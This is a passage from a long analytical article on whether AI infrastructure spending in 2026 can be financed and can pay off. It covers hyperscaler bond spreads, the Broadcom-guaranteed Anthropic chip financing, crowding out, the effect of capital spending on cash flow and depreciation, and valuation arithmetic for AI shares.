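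Brill wrote that Invesco was keeping some cash in reserve because he expected AI debt to become cheaper as more borrowers competed for capital. If enough investors hold back for the same reason, AI companies will have to pay more to borrow now, even though investors have the money to lend.

Solomon said capital would be available at reasonable valuations. That condition on price matters because a borrower can usually find a lender at some interest rate, but the data centre may no longer be worth building at that rate.

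### What borrowers paid in October and November

Bond prices measure this directly. A bond's yield is the yearly return for someone who buys it at today's price and keeps it until the company repays it. Because the payments are fixed, a fall in the price raises the yield. In early November, an Alphabet dollar bond that pays 4.1% a year and matures in 2031 was trading at 95.43 cents per dollar of debt, according to *Alphabet seeks $6bn in bond market as doubts over AI investments grow* (Kitson, 2026). A buyer at that price would earn a little over 5% a year.

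Investors also look at a bond's spread, which is how much more it yields than a safer benchmark, usually a government bond. A bond's yield can rise because interest rates are rising for everyone, but a wider spread means investors want more compensation for lending to that particular company.

Alphabet sold €6 billion of bonds on 2 November, after its shares had lost almost 19% in October. On the previous Thursday, the company had its largest one-day fall ever, losing around $500 billion in value. Investors still ordered more than €17 billion of the new bonds, nearly three times what was on offer. The sale had seven parts, maturing in two to 19 years, and the longest attracted the most interest. This may reflect demand from insurers and pension funds, which have to make payments decades from now and want bonds that last as long. *Will hyperscaler debt send Treasury yields up the wall?* (Baird-Remba,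 2026) describes both groups as turning to the technology companies' debt.

To attract these orders, Alphabet was due to pay a wider spread on every part of the sale than it had in May. The spreads on its older euro bonds had also widened by as much as 0.6 percentage points since they began trading (东方财富网, *Alphabet势将通过欧元债券发行筹集60亿欧元 付出更高溢价吸引买家*, 2026). An extra 0.6 points on €6 billion would cost €36 million a year. That is tiny compared with the $205 billion of capital expenditure Alphabet expects in 2026, so a rise of this size won't make it build less.

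It could matter much more to weaker borrowers. Meta sold its first euro bonds a few days later and received record orders, but *Meta Paid 1.4 Times What Alphabet Did to Borrow in Euros* (Ehsan, 2026) found that buyers demanded better terms from Meta than from Alphabet. CleanSpark, which has a lower credit rating and is developing a data centre for Meta, had to offer investors large concessions in September, according to The Information's *Meta Data Center Deal Tests Limits of AI Debt Markets*. If investors reach a limit, it will probably show first among companies like CleanSpark.

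Alphabet kept finding new buyers for its bonds. By 12 November it had turned to Asia, where investors competed for its first bonds in Hong Kong and Singapore dollars (*Anleger reißen sich um die ersten Asien-Anleihen von Alphabet*, 2026). On 20 November it raised another C$6 billion, or about US$4.2 billion, in Canada (Reuters, *Alphabet raises $6 billion in Canadian bond offering*, 2026). Alphabet borrowed in at least six currencies in 2026, partly because so many investors were willing to lend to it. But a company also has reason to borrow abroad when its usual lenders are nearing their limits, since a fund in Singapore may not yet own any of its bonds.

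By the end of November the wider market was calm. Brill put the average spread on investment-grade bonds (those of companies with good credit ratings) at just under 80 basis points and saw no sign that the heavy borrowing had affected it. But he saw lenders becoming stricter about AI deals. They wanted borrowers to repay sooner, preferred finished data centres to building sites, and asked for stronger leases and more collateral. Oracle's spreads had widened as investors began to question how much it needed to raise.

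Investors supplied roughly $260 billion a year to the hyperscalers, at somewhat higher borrowing costs and on stricter terms. Roman warned about several times as much borrowing, so this doesn't refute him. If he is right, the first signs would be debt sales that attract too few orders, borrowers who cancel deals, and spreads that widen at other companies too.

### How a deal could break

Roman may have had in mind deals like the $63 billion financing for Anthropic's chips, announced on 26 October. According to Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026), a new company set up for the deal will buy chips and networking equipment from Broadcom and lease them to Anthropic. Deliveries start in 2027.

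Second-lien lenders take more risk than first-lien lenders because, if Anthropic stops paying, they get only what remains from the equipment after the first-lien lenders' claims. Bank of America, Citi and Morgan Stanley are arranging about $43.5 billion in first-lien loans, according to two unnamed people cited in KSL's *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion*. That leaves about $19.5 billion for the second lien, and Blackstone is the only lender to have committed any of it so far. Blackstone is therefore lending much less than the $63 billion in the headline, but at greater risk than the first-lien lenders.

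Broadcom has promised to support the value of the equipment by an amount equal to the first-lien loans. If Anthropic stopped paying and the chips sold for only $25 billion, the first-lien lenders would, on the simplest reading of the terms, receive that $25 billion and Broadcom would pay them the missing $18.5 billion. The second-lien lenders would lose all $19.5 billion they lent.

Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, said the transaction "validates that there is capital available to finance such growth". That is true, but Broadcom, which is selling the chips, gave the largest group of lenders a guarantee. The deal shows that investors will lend against Broadcom's credit. It is weaker evidence that they would lend against Anthropic's prospects or the resale value of used chips.

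Broadcom is also most likely to have to pay the lenders under the guarantee when its own sales are falling, because a drop in demand for AI would reduce both those sales and the price of used chips. It had already promised up to $29 billion in a $35 billion deal for Anthropic, which would bring the two guarantees to as much as $72.5 billion. The rating firm Moody's regards Broadcom as one of the strongest large technology companies, but warned that its risk would increase if it did several such deals in a short time.

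More deals of this type are likely. In August Nvidia formed partnerships with six financial firms, including Blackstone, to raise more than $500 billion for AI and help customers pay for its chips, according to 杨's *四大华尔街巨头630亿美元豪掷Anthropic算力，博通为芯片残值托底*.

At the Shanghai conference, the former US treasury secretary Robert Rubin thought it very unlikely that such a failure would lead to a general collapse. He said large American banks do most of the lending to AI companies and have plenty of capital to absorb losses. He expected at most some trouble at individual firms, perhaps among lenders that aren't banks.

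Knot was more worried about those other lenders. Private credit funds, which lend directly to companies instead of buying bonds on a public market, get about 30% of their money from banks, so their losses could spread to banks. Central banks would also have less freedom to help than in earlier crises, because inflation is now above their targets and lending more freely could raise it further. Rubin's argument is weaker for the commitments Knot described than for loans that banks hold openly, because nobody knows how large those commitments are.

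### Crowding out

Roman worried about what heavy borrowing might do to AI deals, while Pick worried that it would crowd out other companies. At the same summit, Xiao Yuanqi, deputy head of China's National Financial Regulatory Administration, said this was already happening. AsiaOne's *AI investment is becoming overly concentrated, Chinese official says* (2026) quotes Xiao as saying that global investment was "overly concentrated" in AI, and that for traditional industries this "raises borrowing costs and increases the financial burden on these firms". Companies that pay more interest have less to invest in their own growth, and their lenders face more risk.

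When companies offer more bonds than investors want at current prices, prices fall and yields rise until enough buyers appear. This can raise borrowing costs for unrelated companies in two ways. AI bonds may compete with government bonds and push up the interest rate that all other borrowing is based on. Or they may take up the money that investors set aside for corporate debt, which would widen spreads for every company.

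Some evidence supports the first effect. From January to September 2026, the five largest hyperscalers sold about $160 billion of dollar debt with an average life of 16.5 years, equal to a fifth of what the US Treasury raised from bonds of ten years or more. Leilei Lu and Fan (Dora) Xia, economists at AMRO, a research organisation that monitors East and Southeast Asian economies, studied 14 hyperscaler bond sales between January 2023 and October 2026. On days when a company announced a sale, the yield on ten-year US government bonds rose about 3.8 basis points more than on other days, according to Newsroom America's *AI Bond Boom Lifts US Treasury Yields, AMRO Analysis Finds* (2026).

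The breakdown of the rise in yields supports their explanation. Most of the rise was in real yields, which exclude expected inflation. Investors also demanded a clearly higher term premium, the extra return for lending over a long period. Expected inflation and expected short-term interest rates barely changed. We would expect this pattern if investors were reacting to a larger supply of long bonds, or to the prospect of more investment.

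But the effect is small. A company borrowing $100 million would pay an extra $38,000 a year in interest if its rate rose by 3.8 basis points. If the effects of all 14 sales were permanent and could be added together, they would raise yields by about half a percentage point, which would be serious. But the study doesn't establish that the effects last, and yields moved little on the later days when buyers paid for their bonds. Companies also choose when to announce a sale. If they prefer days when investors feel optimistic and are moving out of government bonds, yields would tend to rise on those days anyway. On the other hand, the economists point out that investors often expect a large sale, so some of the effect may come before the announcement.

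The evidence on spreads goes against Xiao and Pick. Reuters found in September that spreads outside AI were close to their lowest ever and that traditional companies were attracting many more orders than they needed. Investors who wanted to avoid AI still had to put their money somewhere, and some of it went to drug companies and insurers. AI borrowing may therefore have lowered spreads for the companies that crowding out is supposed to hurt.

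Those companies were still paying high interest by recent standards, with yields on investment-grade bonds near the top fifth of their range over the past decade. But this was mainly because government bond yields were high, and those depend on inflation, central banks and government deficits as well as AI. Xiao's claim may also fit bank loans or private credit better than public bonds, and small companies better than the large companies that issue such bonds.

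Xiao's full speech was more favourable to AI than these remarks suggest. *国家金融监督管理总局副局长肖远企：AI泡沫长期可被市场消化* (李, 2026) reports that he called AI the most disruptive technological revolution so far. He cited research that puts its current contribution to growth at about 0.5–1% in the United States and 0.1–0.3% in Europe. If these are percentage points, the United States may already be getting the boost that Pick forecast. If they are shares of total growth, the contribution is tiny, because 1% of a 2% growth rate is 0.02 percentage points.

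Xiao also said that nearly every major technological revolution had produced bubbles of some size. He said some never burst, although the word "bubble" usually implies that they do, and others burst without causing a recession because the new technology had made the economy more productive. The gains might take years or decades to arrive, but in the long run the economy could absorb a bubble and create more value than it had lost. He still wanted governments to prepare policies because nobody could yet predict the path of the AI cycle.

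This is compatible with Roman's warning, because the two considered different losses over different periods. A bankrupt company's data centre can keep serving customers under a new owner who bought it cheaply, so the economy keeps much of the benefit while the original lenders lose their money. Lenders also can't wait decades for productivity to rise if the loan is due in five years. Buyers of the 100-year sterling bonds Alphabet sold in February are a rare exception.

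## How data centre spending changes technology companies' finances

Jenny Johnson of Franklin Templeton warned in Hong Kong that the leading technology platforms, which used to need little capital and had plenty of cash, are becoming businesses with enormous capital expenditure and heavy physical assets. 金融界 reports that she saw signs the AI investment cycle might already have gone too far.

Once a company has written a search engine or an app, serving another million users costs fairly little, so it keeps much of the extra revenue as cash. AI is more expensive to expand because every answer takes computing time, so a company that doubles its AI customers needs a lot more equipment. FI Desk's *Hyperscaler spending rings credit alarm bells* (2026) reports S&P's forecast that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle will spend 38% of their revenue on capital expenditure in 2026.

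### Cash falls before profit

Suppose a company collects $100 billion a year in cash from its operations and spends $25 billion a year on equipment, leaving free cash flow of $75 billion. If it raises its capital expenditure to $110 billion, free cash flow drops to minus $10 billion in the same year, even though its customers pay as much as before.

Reported profit falls more slowly, because the cost reaches it in yearly instalments called depreciation. If the equipment lasts five years, each $110 billion purchase takes $22 billion a year off profit for five years. The company is also still depreciating the previous four years' purchases, at $5 billion a year each. Leaving out tax and interest, its accounts look like this, in billions of dollars:

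| Year | Capital expenditure | Free cash flow | Depreciation | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 25 | 75 | 25 | 75 |
| 1 | 110 | −10 | 42 | 58 |
| 2 | 110 | −10 | 59 | 41 |
| 3 | 110 | −10 | 76 | 24 |
| 4 | 110 | −10 | 93 | 7 |
| 5 | 110 | −10 | 110 | −10 |

In the first year, cash falls by $85 billion and profit by only $17 billion. By the fifth year, profit is also down by $85 billion. This worst case assumes that the new equipment earns nothing. To make $75 billion of profit again in year five, the company would have to increase its operating cash by about 13% a year, to $185 billion.

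Free cash flow can mislead too. If the company went back to spending $25 billion in year six, free cash flow would return to $75 billion at once, but profit would be only $7 billion because the company would still be depreciating equipment it had already bought.

### How long the chips last

Managers have to estimate how long equipment will last, and for AI equipment the estimate makes a large difference to annual depreciation. Alphabet plans capital expenditure of $195–205 billion in 2026, about 60% of it on servers, the computers that hold the chips, according to S&P Global (2026). Spreading that roughly $120 billion over six years would mean depreciation of $20 billion a year, while spreading it over three years would mean $40 billion a year.

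If Alphabet assumed the servers would last six years and they became worthless after three, they would still be on its books at $60 billion. Alphabet would have to write that off at once, and its profit in each of those three years would have been $20 billion too high.

How much cash Alphabet spends depends on how long its servers actually last, not on the lifespan it assumes in its accounts. To keep $120 billion worth of servers running indefinitely, a company has to replace $20 billion of them a year if they last six years and $40 billion if they last three.

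An old chip may still work but use more electricity per calculation than a new one. Customers will rent it anyway while computing power is scarce, but in a glut owners will switch off the oldest chips first. An estimate of a chip's life is therefore partly a forecast of demand, and a company that is too optimistic about AI will probably also report too much profit.

Hyperscalers increasingly lease data centres instead of building them, according to CreditSights' *Hyperscaler Capex 2026 Estimates*, so more of their own capital expenditure goes on short-lived equipment. This makes the estimate of that equipment's useful life more important.

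### Alphabet and Amazon

Both companies published results for July to September in the week before the summit, and both were spending more cash than they collected.

| July–September 2026 | Alphabet | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Cash from operations | $42.3 billion | $42.4 billion |
| Capital expenditure | $51.4 billion | $75.9 billion |
| Free cash flow | −$9.1 billion | −$33.5 billion |
| Operating profit | $40.6 billion | $28.1 billion |

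Alphabet's capital expenditure was a record (Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*). The company needs to spend another $63–73 billion in the last quarter to meet its plan for the year (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). During the third quarter it sold $28.7 billion of notes and $12.4 billion of shares. It had priced an $84.75 billion share sale in June (FactSet, 2026), so the company had already raised equity when Gray spoke of Google doing so.

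Amazon's quarter resembles the first year of the invented company. Its operating profit was 13.9% of sales, its highest ever, according to Newsroom America's *Amazon Posts Record 13.9% Operating Margin as AWS Sales Jump 39%* (2026). Yet its free cash flow for the twelve months to September was minus $42.4 billion, down from $14.8 billion a year earlier. Most of the fall came after June, when Amazon (2026) reported a twelve-month figure of minus $7.6 billion.

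According to 董's *-335亿美元！亚马逊的这个数字，“吓蒙”了市场*, analysts had expected Amazon's shortfall to be $7.7 billion for the third quarter alone, less than a quarter of the actual figure. The article adds that Amazon kept its 2026 spending plan at about $220 billion but had already spent some $172 billion, which leaves $48 billion for the last quarter, 37% less than in the third. Either Amazon is about to cut its spending sharply, which is odd for a company that says demand exceeds supply, or the plan is out of date.

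Operating profit is a better guide here than net profit, because net profit also reflects tax and gains or losses on investments, which don't show whether data centres are profitable. Alphabet's net profit fell by 24% although its operating profit rose by 30%. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) attributes the fall mainly to an $8.7 billion loss on its shareholdings, after a $10.7 billion gain a year earlier. Amazon's net profit of $62.6 billion in the second quarter included $53.4 billion of other pre-tax income, primarily from its investments in Anthropic.

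Johnson's description fits these accounts, but that doesn't mean the companies are short of money. In October she recommended the short-term debt of large technology companies because they had strong cash flow and balance sheets, 东方财富网 reports. She was more wary of their long-term bonds, because nobody knows how the technology will develop. *Franklin Templeton CEO Warns AI Debt Is 'Very Complex'* (Puri, 2026) also lists complicated financing among the risks. Johnson's two positions are compatible. Amazon's existing businesses brought in $168.3 billion of operating cash over twelve months, 29% more than a year earlier, which greatly helps a lender who wants repayment in two years, but one who has to wait twenty depends much more on whether the new data centres earn back their cost.

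### S&P's forecast

S&P forecasts that the five usual hyperscalers and SpaceX will together spend more than $7 trillion between 2025 and 2030. AsiaOne dates the forecast to October, but EconoTimes' *S&P Has Not Estimated Additional Hyperscaler AI Debt Exposure* (2026) traces the figure to an S&P report of 3 September.

S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) forecasts negative free cash flow at all six companies in both 2026 and 2027. S&P doesn't expect a recovery until 2029, a year later than Brill does. It generally assumes in its models that 2028 will be a turning point, with revenue growing faster and capital expenditure growing more slowly.

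S&P had been more optimistic earlier in the year. FI Desk reports that it expected yearly spending to reach $1 trillion by 2029 and a recovery to start in 2027 or 2028. By August it was forecasting more than $1.3 trillion for 2027 and a later recovery. Unlike the earlier figure, the August one includes SpaceX, which probably accounts for only a small part of the increase.

S&P's forecast of a later recovery also depends partly on an assumption. According to *标普罕见拉响AI基建信用警报* (鲍, 2026), S&P found that none of the six companies publishes its return on AI investment, so it assumed that companies of this size probably know what they are doing and that the investments will eventually pay off. This is reasonable, but it means the forecast can't be used as evidence that the spending will pay off.

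Oracle is the least able to absorb a credit downgrade. It planned $90–95 billion of capital expenditure for the financial year ending in May 2027, while S&P had expected $60 billion. S&P cut Oracle's credit rating in July, saying "we underestimated the scale of the investments required", according to PPC Land. S&P now forecasts that Oracle will have a cash deficit of nearly $42 billion for that year, up from $24 billion. Oracle's rating is the lowest that still counts as investment grade. One more cut would turn about $117 billion of its dollar bonds into junk, which many funds are not allowed to hold. Alphabet's rating is close to the top of the scale, so its finances could get much worse without its bonds becoming junk.

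### Why the totals differ

Published totals for 2026 range from under half a trillion dollars to more than a trillion, mostly because they count different things.

| Total for 2026 | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| About $450 billion | CreditSights, early forecast | Hyperscalers' spending on AI only, about 75% of their capital expenditure |
| More than $730 billion | AsiaOne | Technology companies' combined spending |
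| About $750 billion | S&P, in FI Desk | All capital expenditure by five companies |
| More than $1 trillion | Goldman Sachs, in 证券时报 | AI investment worldwide |

A company's own spending figure may include things that have little to do with data centres. Amazon's $220 billion also pays for robots and satellites (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). Some totals subtract money from the sale of old equipment and others don't. Amazon's third-quarter total is $77.3 billion before that subtraction and $75.9 billion after it. Companies' financial years also differ, so a total for "2026" may include some of Oracle's spending from 2025 or 2027.

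Leases cause a bigger problem because they can keep large commitments out of capital expenditure. A company that builds a data centre for $10 billion reports $10 billion of capital expenditure. If it rents the same building for 15 years at $1 billion a year, it may report none, although it has promised to pay $15 billion. Its free cash flow will look much better in the first year than if it had built. Moody's warns in *Hyperscalers' reported AI-related lease commitments may understate economic risk* (2026) that even disclosed commitments depend on accounting rules that require a lot of judgement about the future. According to Rijo's *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (2026), Alphabet's latest filing lists $1.08 trillion of commitments, some of them due after 2031. That is more than five times its planned capital expenditure for 2026.

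### Whether the spending pays

Amazon and Alphabet reply that customers are waiting for the capacity. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told investors that customers took it almost as fast as Amazon installed it. S&P Global reports that Alphabet has been renting computing power from other companies at a higher cost than its own, which it would be unlikely to do if its own chips were idle.

Their cloud businesses, which rent out computing power, are also very profitable. Sales at Amazon's cloud unit, AWS, rose 39% to $46 billion in the third quarter, and its operating profit rose from $11.4 billion to $17.8 billion. Google Cloud's sales doubled to $30.7 billion, and its operating profit rose from $3.6 billion to $11.1 billion.

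董 objects that each dollar AWS might bring in requires up to almost four dollars of new spending. But the spending buys equipment that should earn money for several years, so it makes more sense to compare it with the extra profit per year. If AWS keeps up the third quarter's improvement, its annual profit will be about $26 billion higher than in 2025. That is 12% of Amazon's planned capital expenditure for 2026, or 20% of the $128 billion it spent in 2025. The 2025 figure is probably the fairer comparison because much of this year's equipment isn't running yet. Google Cloud's improvement is worth about $30 billion a year, or 15% of Alphabet's planned spending. These returns are already net of depreciation, and they are good for companies that can borrow at around 5%.

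These results may not last, though. Depreciation on the newest equipment has barely begun, and it depends on the companies' own estimates of how long chips will last. Some of the extra profit also came from older data centres. AI developers that pay their bills with investors' money may have to cancel orders if the investors lose interest. Still, the results support Solomon's claim that short-term returns on computing power are attractive. It is harder to know whether the next trillion dollars of spending will earn as much as the previous few hundred billion did.

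### The argument that rivals will overinvest

Claudio Irigoyen, Bank of America's chief global economist, thinks the companies will build too much even if each of them acts sensibly. At the October conference in Shanghai, he said that every part of the AI industry, from energy and chips to cloud computing and models, has features of a winner-take-all market. Each company invests in the hope of winning, but they can't all win, so he argued that together they must be investing too much, 证券时报 reports.

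Suppose four companies compete for a market that will be worth $400 billion to the winner and nothing to the others. Each has a one-in-four chance of winning, worth $100 billion on average, so it makes sense for each to spend $75 billion. The three losers lose $225 billion between them, but the winner gains $325 billion, so the industry as a whole ends up $100 billion ahead.

The industry as a whole will lose money only if the companies misjudge something. If each of the four believed it had a 40% chance of winning the $400 billion prize, each would be willing to spend up to $160 billion, and together they could spend $640 billion. Irigoyen's argument gives a good reason to expect many losers. To show that AI investment will fail overall, Irigoyen would also have to show that the companies are overconfident or that the prize is smaller than everyone expects.

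AWS and Google Cloud are both growing quickly, and each keeps more than a third of its sales as operating profit, so cloud computing is not currently a winner-take-all market. The market for AI models may be closer to one, since customers can abandon the second-best model quite easily.

If demand for computing power is strong, a company that loses the AI race can recover some of its money by renting its data centres to the winner. Irigoyen pointed out that when investment slows, investors will have to work out whether some companies have dropped out or final demand was smaller than they had expected. If some companies have dropped out, rents for used chips should hold up fairly well. If demand was smaller than expected, rents would fall for everyone, and the chips would keep losing value while their owners waited for customers.

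## Whether AI companies' profits can justify their prices

A data centre can earn back its cost while shareholders in the company that built it lose money, if they paid for more profit than the company ever makes. Connaughton, Pinto, Jonsson, Marks and Zhao all worried about some version of this, but some of them could be right and others wrong. Connaughton and Pinto thought at least some prices were too high, and Jonsson's point about slow adoption is one reason they might be. Marks could be right that shares are crowded, and Zhao that they are hard to value, even if AI shares go on to do very well, because such shares can still be cheap.

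### What a delay costs

A simple calculation illustrates Pinto's argument. Suppose investors require a return of 10% a year and expect a company to be worth $1.61 trillion in five years. They will pay $1 trillion for it today, because $1 trillion growing at 10% a year reaches that value in five years (1.1⁵ ≈ 1.61). If they then learn that the company will take eight years to get there, they will pay only about $750 billion ($1.61 trillion ÷ 1.1⁸). The shares immediately lose a quarter of their value, even though the company will eventually be worth as much as investors expected.

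| Years until the company is worth $1.61 trillion | Value today if investors require 10% a year | If they require 12% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | $1 trillion | $0.91 trillion |
| 6 | $0.91 trillion | $0.82 trillion |
| 8 | $0.75 trillion | $0.65 trillion |
| 10 | $0.62 trillion | $0.52 trillion |

The last column matters because investors usually require higher returns from shares when interest rates are high. Marks told CNBC on 30 October that he expected rates to stay near their current level for the next few years, 金融界 reports. If he is right, shareholders can't count on lower rates to make up for a delay.

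Whoever holds the shares when opinion changes takes the loss. Somebody who buys at $750 billion can expect 10% a year again. The original buyer who holds for all eight years will have earned about 6% a year, slightly more than the roughly 5% on Alphabet's bond maturing in 2031, but with far more risk. Pinto can therefore be bullish on AI and still expect a correction in AI shares.

A delay can also cost more than the table shows. Several hyperscalers already have negative free cash flow. If the three-year delay forces the company to find another $100 billion in today's money, its shares are worth $650 billion.

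A fall in price does not necessarily make a share cheap. Duprey (2026), in *Billionaire Howard Marks Has a Warning for AI Investors*, gives the example of a $100 share in a company that investors expect to earn $5 per share in five years. If the price falls to $80 but the estimate falls to $3, the share goes from 20 times its expected earnings to almost 27 times.

### How much growth prices assume

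AsiaOne quotes Pinto as saying that the curve "may not be as steep as the market is pricing", but gives no figure for the steepness the market is pricing. A rough measure is the forward price-earnings ratio, the share price divided by the profit per share that analysts expect over the next year. In October 2026 the five largest technology companies in the S&P 500 had an average ratio of about 23 (董, *霍华德·马克斯：如果所有人都在谈论泡沫，那么泡沫可能还没破*, 2026). The equivalent figure was about 65 a month before the internet bubble peaked in 2000. On 5 November the television commentator Jim Cramer put Nvidia's ratio below 12 and said the shares would "prove to be a bargain" (Thoelcke, *Wall Street's Loudest Voices Split on Whether the AI Trade Is Finished*, 2026).

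If a company's payments to its owners grow at the same rate for ever, its value is next year's payment divided by the gap between the required return and the growth rate. A company that will pay out $4 billion next year and grow by 6% a year is worth $100 billion to investors who require 10%, because $4 billion is 4% of $100 billion. Working backwards from the price gives the growth that investors are paying for:

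| Shares | Price divided by next year's profit | Yearly growth needed if owners receive all the profit | If they receive half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, November 2026 | 12 | 1.7% | 5.8% |
| Five largest technology companies, October 2026 | 23 | 5.7% | 7.8% |
| Five largest technology companies, early 2000 | 65 | 8.5% | 9.2% |

No company can grow faster than the whole economy forever, and the US economy grows by perhaps 4–5% a year before adjusting for inflation. The prices of the five giants therefore make sense only if their profits grow quickly for some years before slowing. The growth they need depends on how much of their profit they have to reinvest in data centres, and they are now reinvesting a great deal. Still, investors are counting on much less growth than they did in 2000. If Nvidia can pay out most of its profit, its price requires hardly any growth.

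This is fairly strong evidence that not every AI share is absurdly expensive, but it is weaker evidence against Pinto's view, because the ratio depends on analysts' forecasts, which he doubts. If Nvidia earns 40% less than they expect, its ratio is 20 instead of 12. 董 reports another objection from the market strategist Michael O'Rourke, who says a low ratio doesn't prove that a company's price is reasonable, because borrowing usually lowers the ratio. More debt makes the shares riskier, so investors pay less for each dollar of profit.

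US shares look more expensive on the cyclically adjusted price-earnings ratio, or CAPE, than on the forward ratio. CAPE divides share prices by average inflation-adjusted profits over the past ten years. It was about 41 for the US market, close to the record of 44 from 1999. CAPE needs no forecast, but it overstates how expensive companies are when a recent jump in profits lasts. The forward ratio is therefore the better guide if AI has permanently raised profits, and CAPE is better if profits are only temporarily high because everybody is buying chips at once.

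Two of the people Thoelcke quotes disagree about how suddenly that could change. Skanda Amarnath thinks that AI capital expenditure tends to be "on or off" and that housing or some other industry couldn't quickly replace it. Timna Tanners, who covers metals and mining companies at Wells Fargo, calls the spending already in place "pretty sticky" and sees 2028 as the real test. On Tanners' view, Nvidia could meet its forecasts for 2027 and still deserve a low price, because investors would expect weaker years after an unusually good one.

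The same calculation applies to Connaughton's question of whether returns can match valuations. The company worth $1 trillion today has to be worth $1.61 trillion in five years. If investors then pay 25 times yearly profit, it needs to earn $64 billion a year, or $107 billion if they pay only 15 times. Profits of this size are possible, since Alphabet made an operating profit of $40.6 billion in a single quarter, but it took more than two decades to reach that level. 金融界 reports that Connaughton was talking about some AI companies, and his doubt is more convincing for young companies with little or no profit than for Alphabet.

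### Adoption

Jonsson complained that customers are adopting AI, and paying for it, more slowly than AI companies expect. 金融界's account has no figures to support this, and whether she is right depends largely on what she meant by adoption. Shareholders care mostly about how much customers pay, and a company that has adopted AI by buying every employee a chatbot subscription may pay less than a smaller rival whose ten programmers run AI agents all day.

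By that measure, Google Cloud's growth and Gray's twenty-fold figure suggest that adoption is fast. But Jonsson was comparing adoption with expectations. If AI companies built for demand to triple and it only doubles, demand will still fall short of what they built for.

The gap may also persist because spending keeps growing. At the 2025 summit, Georges Elhedery, chief executive of the bank HSBC, said that companies' current revenue might not justify what they were spending on AI. William Ford of the investment firm General Atlantic agreed, and compared AI to railways and electricity, whose value was hard to judge in their early years (Asianet Newsable). A year later the cloud businesses had much more revenue, but AI spending was also much higher, and investors were still asking whether the revenue justified it.

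Ming Lu, an adviser at the private equity firm KKR, is more pessimistic than Jonsson. Lu (2026) argues in *The U.S. market has never been more focused on one single bet* that companies spent five decades adopting digital technology without becoming more productive, and that AI's payoff will also take decades. If so, customers could adopt AI on schedule and still gain little from it.

That would undermine Pick's forecast of faster growth. It is less clearly bad for shareholders, because a supplier can earn good profits from customers whose productivity barely changes. A law firm, for example, may keep paying for AI because its competitors have it. But customers may eventually decide that the benefit doesn't justify the bill, and cancel or switch to a cheaper model.

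### Revenue that nobody can estimate

Zhao thought there was a more basic difficulty. He said "our ability to really know what this technology will do" and what it might earn is very limited, because nobody has seen anything like it. He said this was why AI shares were so volatile.

Suppose a company has an even chance of being worth $3 trillion or $220 billion in five years. The average is $1.61 trillion, which, discounted at 10% a year, is worth about $1 trillion today. If investors lower the chance of success to 40% after a disappointing week, the average drops to $1.33 trillion and today's value to about $830 billion. The shares have lost 17% because investors slightly revised their estimate of a probability they couldn't know. Equally good news would raise the shares by the same amount, so Zhao's point is a reason to expect large movements in either direction.

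Marks made a similar point about Anthropic in a Bloomberg interview on 2 November, Duprey reports. Investors often value a company by estimating its earnings five years from now and working out what those earnings are worth today. Marks questioned whether this is reliable for companies like Anthropic, whose technology changes quickly.

Anthropic published its listing documents in late October. On the afternoon of the main summit, Caixin reported that the company's revenue had continued to grow rapidly in the third quarter but its operating profit had turned into a loss. The revenue growth supports Gray's account of demand, while the loss gives reason to ask Connaughton's question about returns.

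The seriousness of the loss depends on its source. A developer with $20 billion of revenue might spend $12 billion running its models for customers and $10 billion training the next one. It would lose $2 billion even though serving customers is profitable. It could make $8 billion by cancelling the training, but if its rivals kept training, their models would soon be better and its customers would leave. Training is a temporary cost only if the race slows down or the developer gets far enough ahead. Otherwise, investors should treat training as a running cost and not count the company as profitable yet.

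Revenue may also grow fast enough to prove these worries unfounded. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the hedge fund SALP, expects AI developers' revenue to grow about fourfold a year. 虎嗅网's *SALP Letter 5与冯骥长文同周发布* (2026) reports his forecast that OpenAI and Anthropic could have combined revenue at a rate of more than $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027. A company with half of that would need a profit margin of only 13% to earn the $64 billion in the earlier example, and it would reach that profit years sooner than the example assumed.

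The forecast is very sensitive to the growth rate. A developer with $50 billion of revenue will have $800 billion in two years if revenue quadruples each year, and $200 billion if it doubles each year. Either rate would be extraordinary in any other industry. 虎嗅网 expects the power supply, the cost of replacing chips, financing and politics to keep growth below Aschenbrenner's projection.

Aschenbrenner, one of the most optimistic investors in AI, doesn't rely on long-range valuations. In his letter, he prefers investing in assets that can earn money in the next few years, such as computing power and memory, to paying for profits that a company might make forever. He therefore agrees with Marks and Zhao that distant forecasts are worth little.

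Eight days after the summit, Marks illustrated the uncertainty with a probability calculation in *A Layman Thinks About AI*. An investor who has a 60% chance of being right about each of the economy, the industry, the company and the market has only a 13% chance of being right about all four, if the four judgments are independent. For AI, he lists six things an investor must get at least somewhat right: the technology, demand for computing power, competition, who benefits, financing and timing. Under the same assumptions, the chance of doing so is less than 5%.

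This calculation probably exaggerates the difficulty, because the six judgments aren't independent. Strong demand makes financing easier, so an investor who is right about one is more likely to be right about the other. Investors can also make several mistakes and still make money if they are lucky enough on the other judgments. People who bet on a fall in prices face the same difficulty, because they also have to get the timing right. Marks concludes that investors can't stay out of AI just because its future is unclear.

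### Crowding and concentration

金融界 reports that Marks thought the recent fall in technology shares was making investors reconsider the risks of a crowded trade. Crowding matters most when investors have borrowed to buy, because they may have to sell regardless of what they think of the company.

Aschenbrenner's fund had to sell shares because it had borrowed heavily. According to 虎嗅网, it gained 439% in the first half of 2026 and held about four dollars of investments for each dollar of its own. At that level of borrowing, a 25% fall wipes out all of a fund's own money. In July the main shares it held fell by more than 30% in a month. Its brokers demanded more cash, and within 36 hours it sold Citadel, a hedge fund separate from Zhao's firm, about $16 billion of shares at a discount. About a day later the US central bank left interest rates unchanged, and the same shares rose by 15–29%. Nothing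 about AI's long-term profits had changed that week, so a fund that had bought the same shares without borrowing could have waited.

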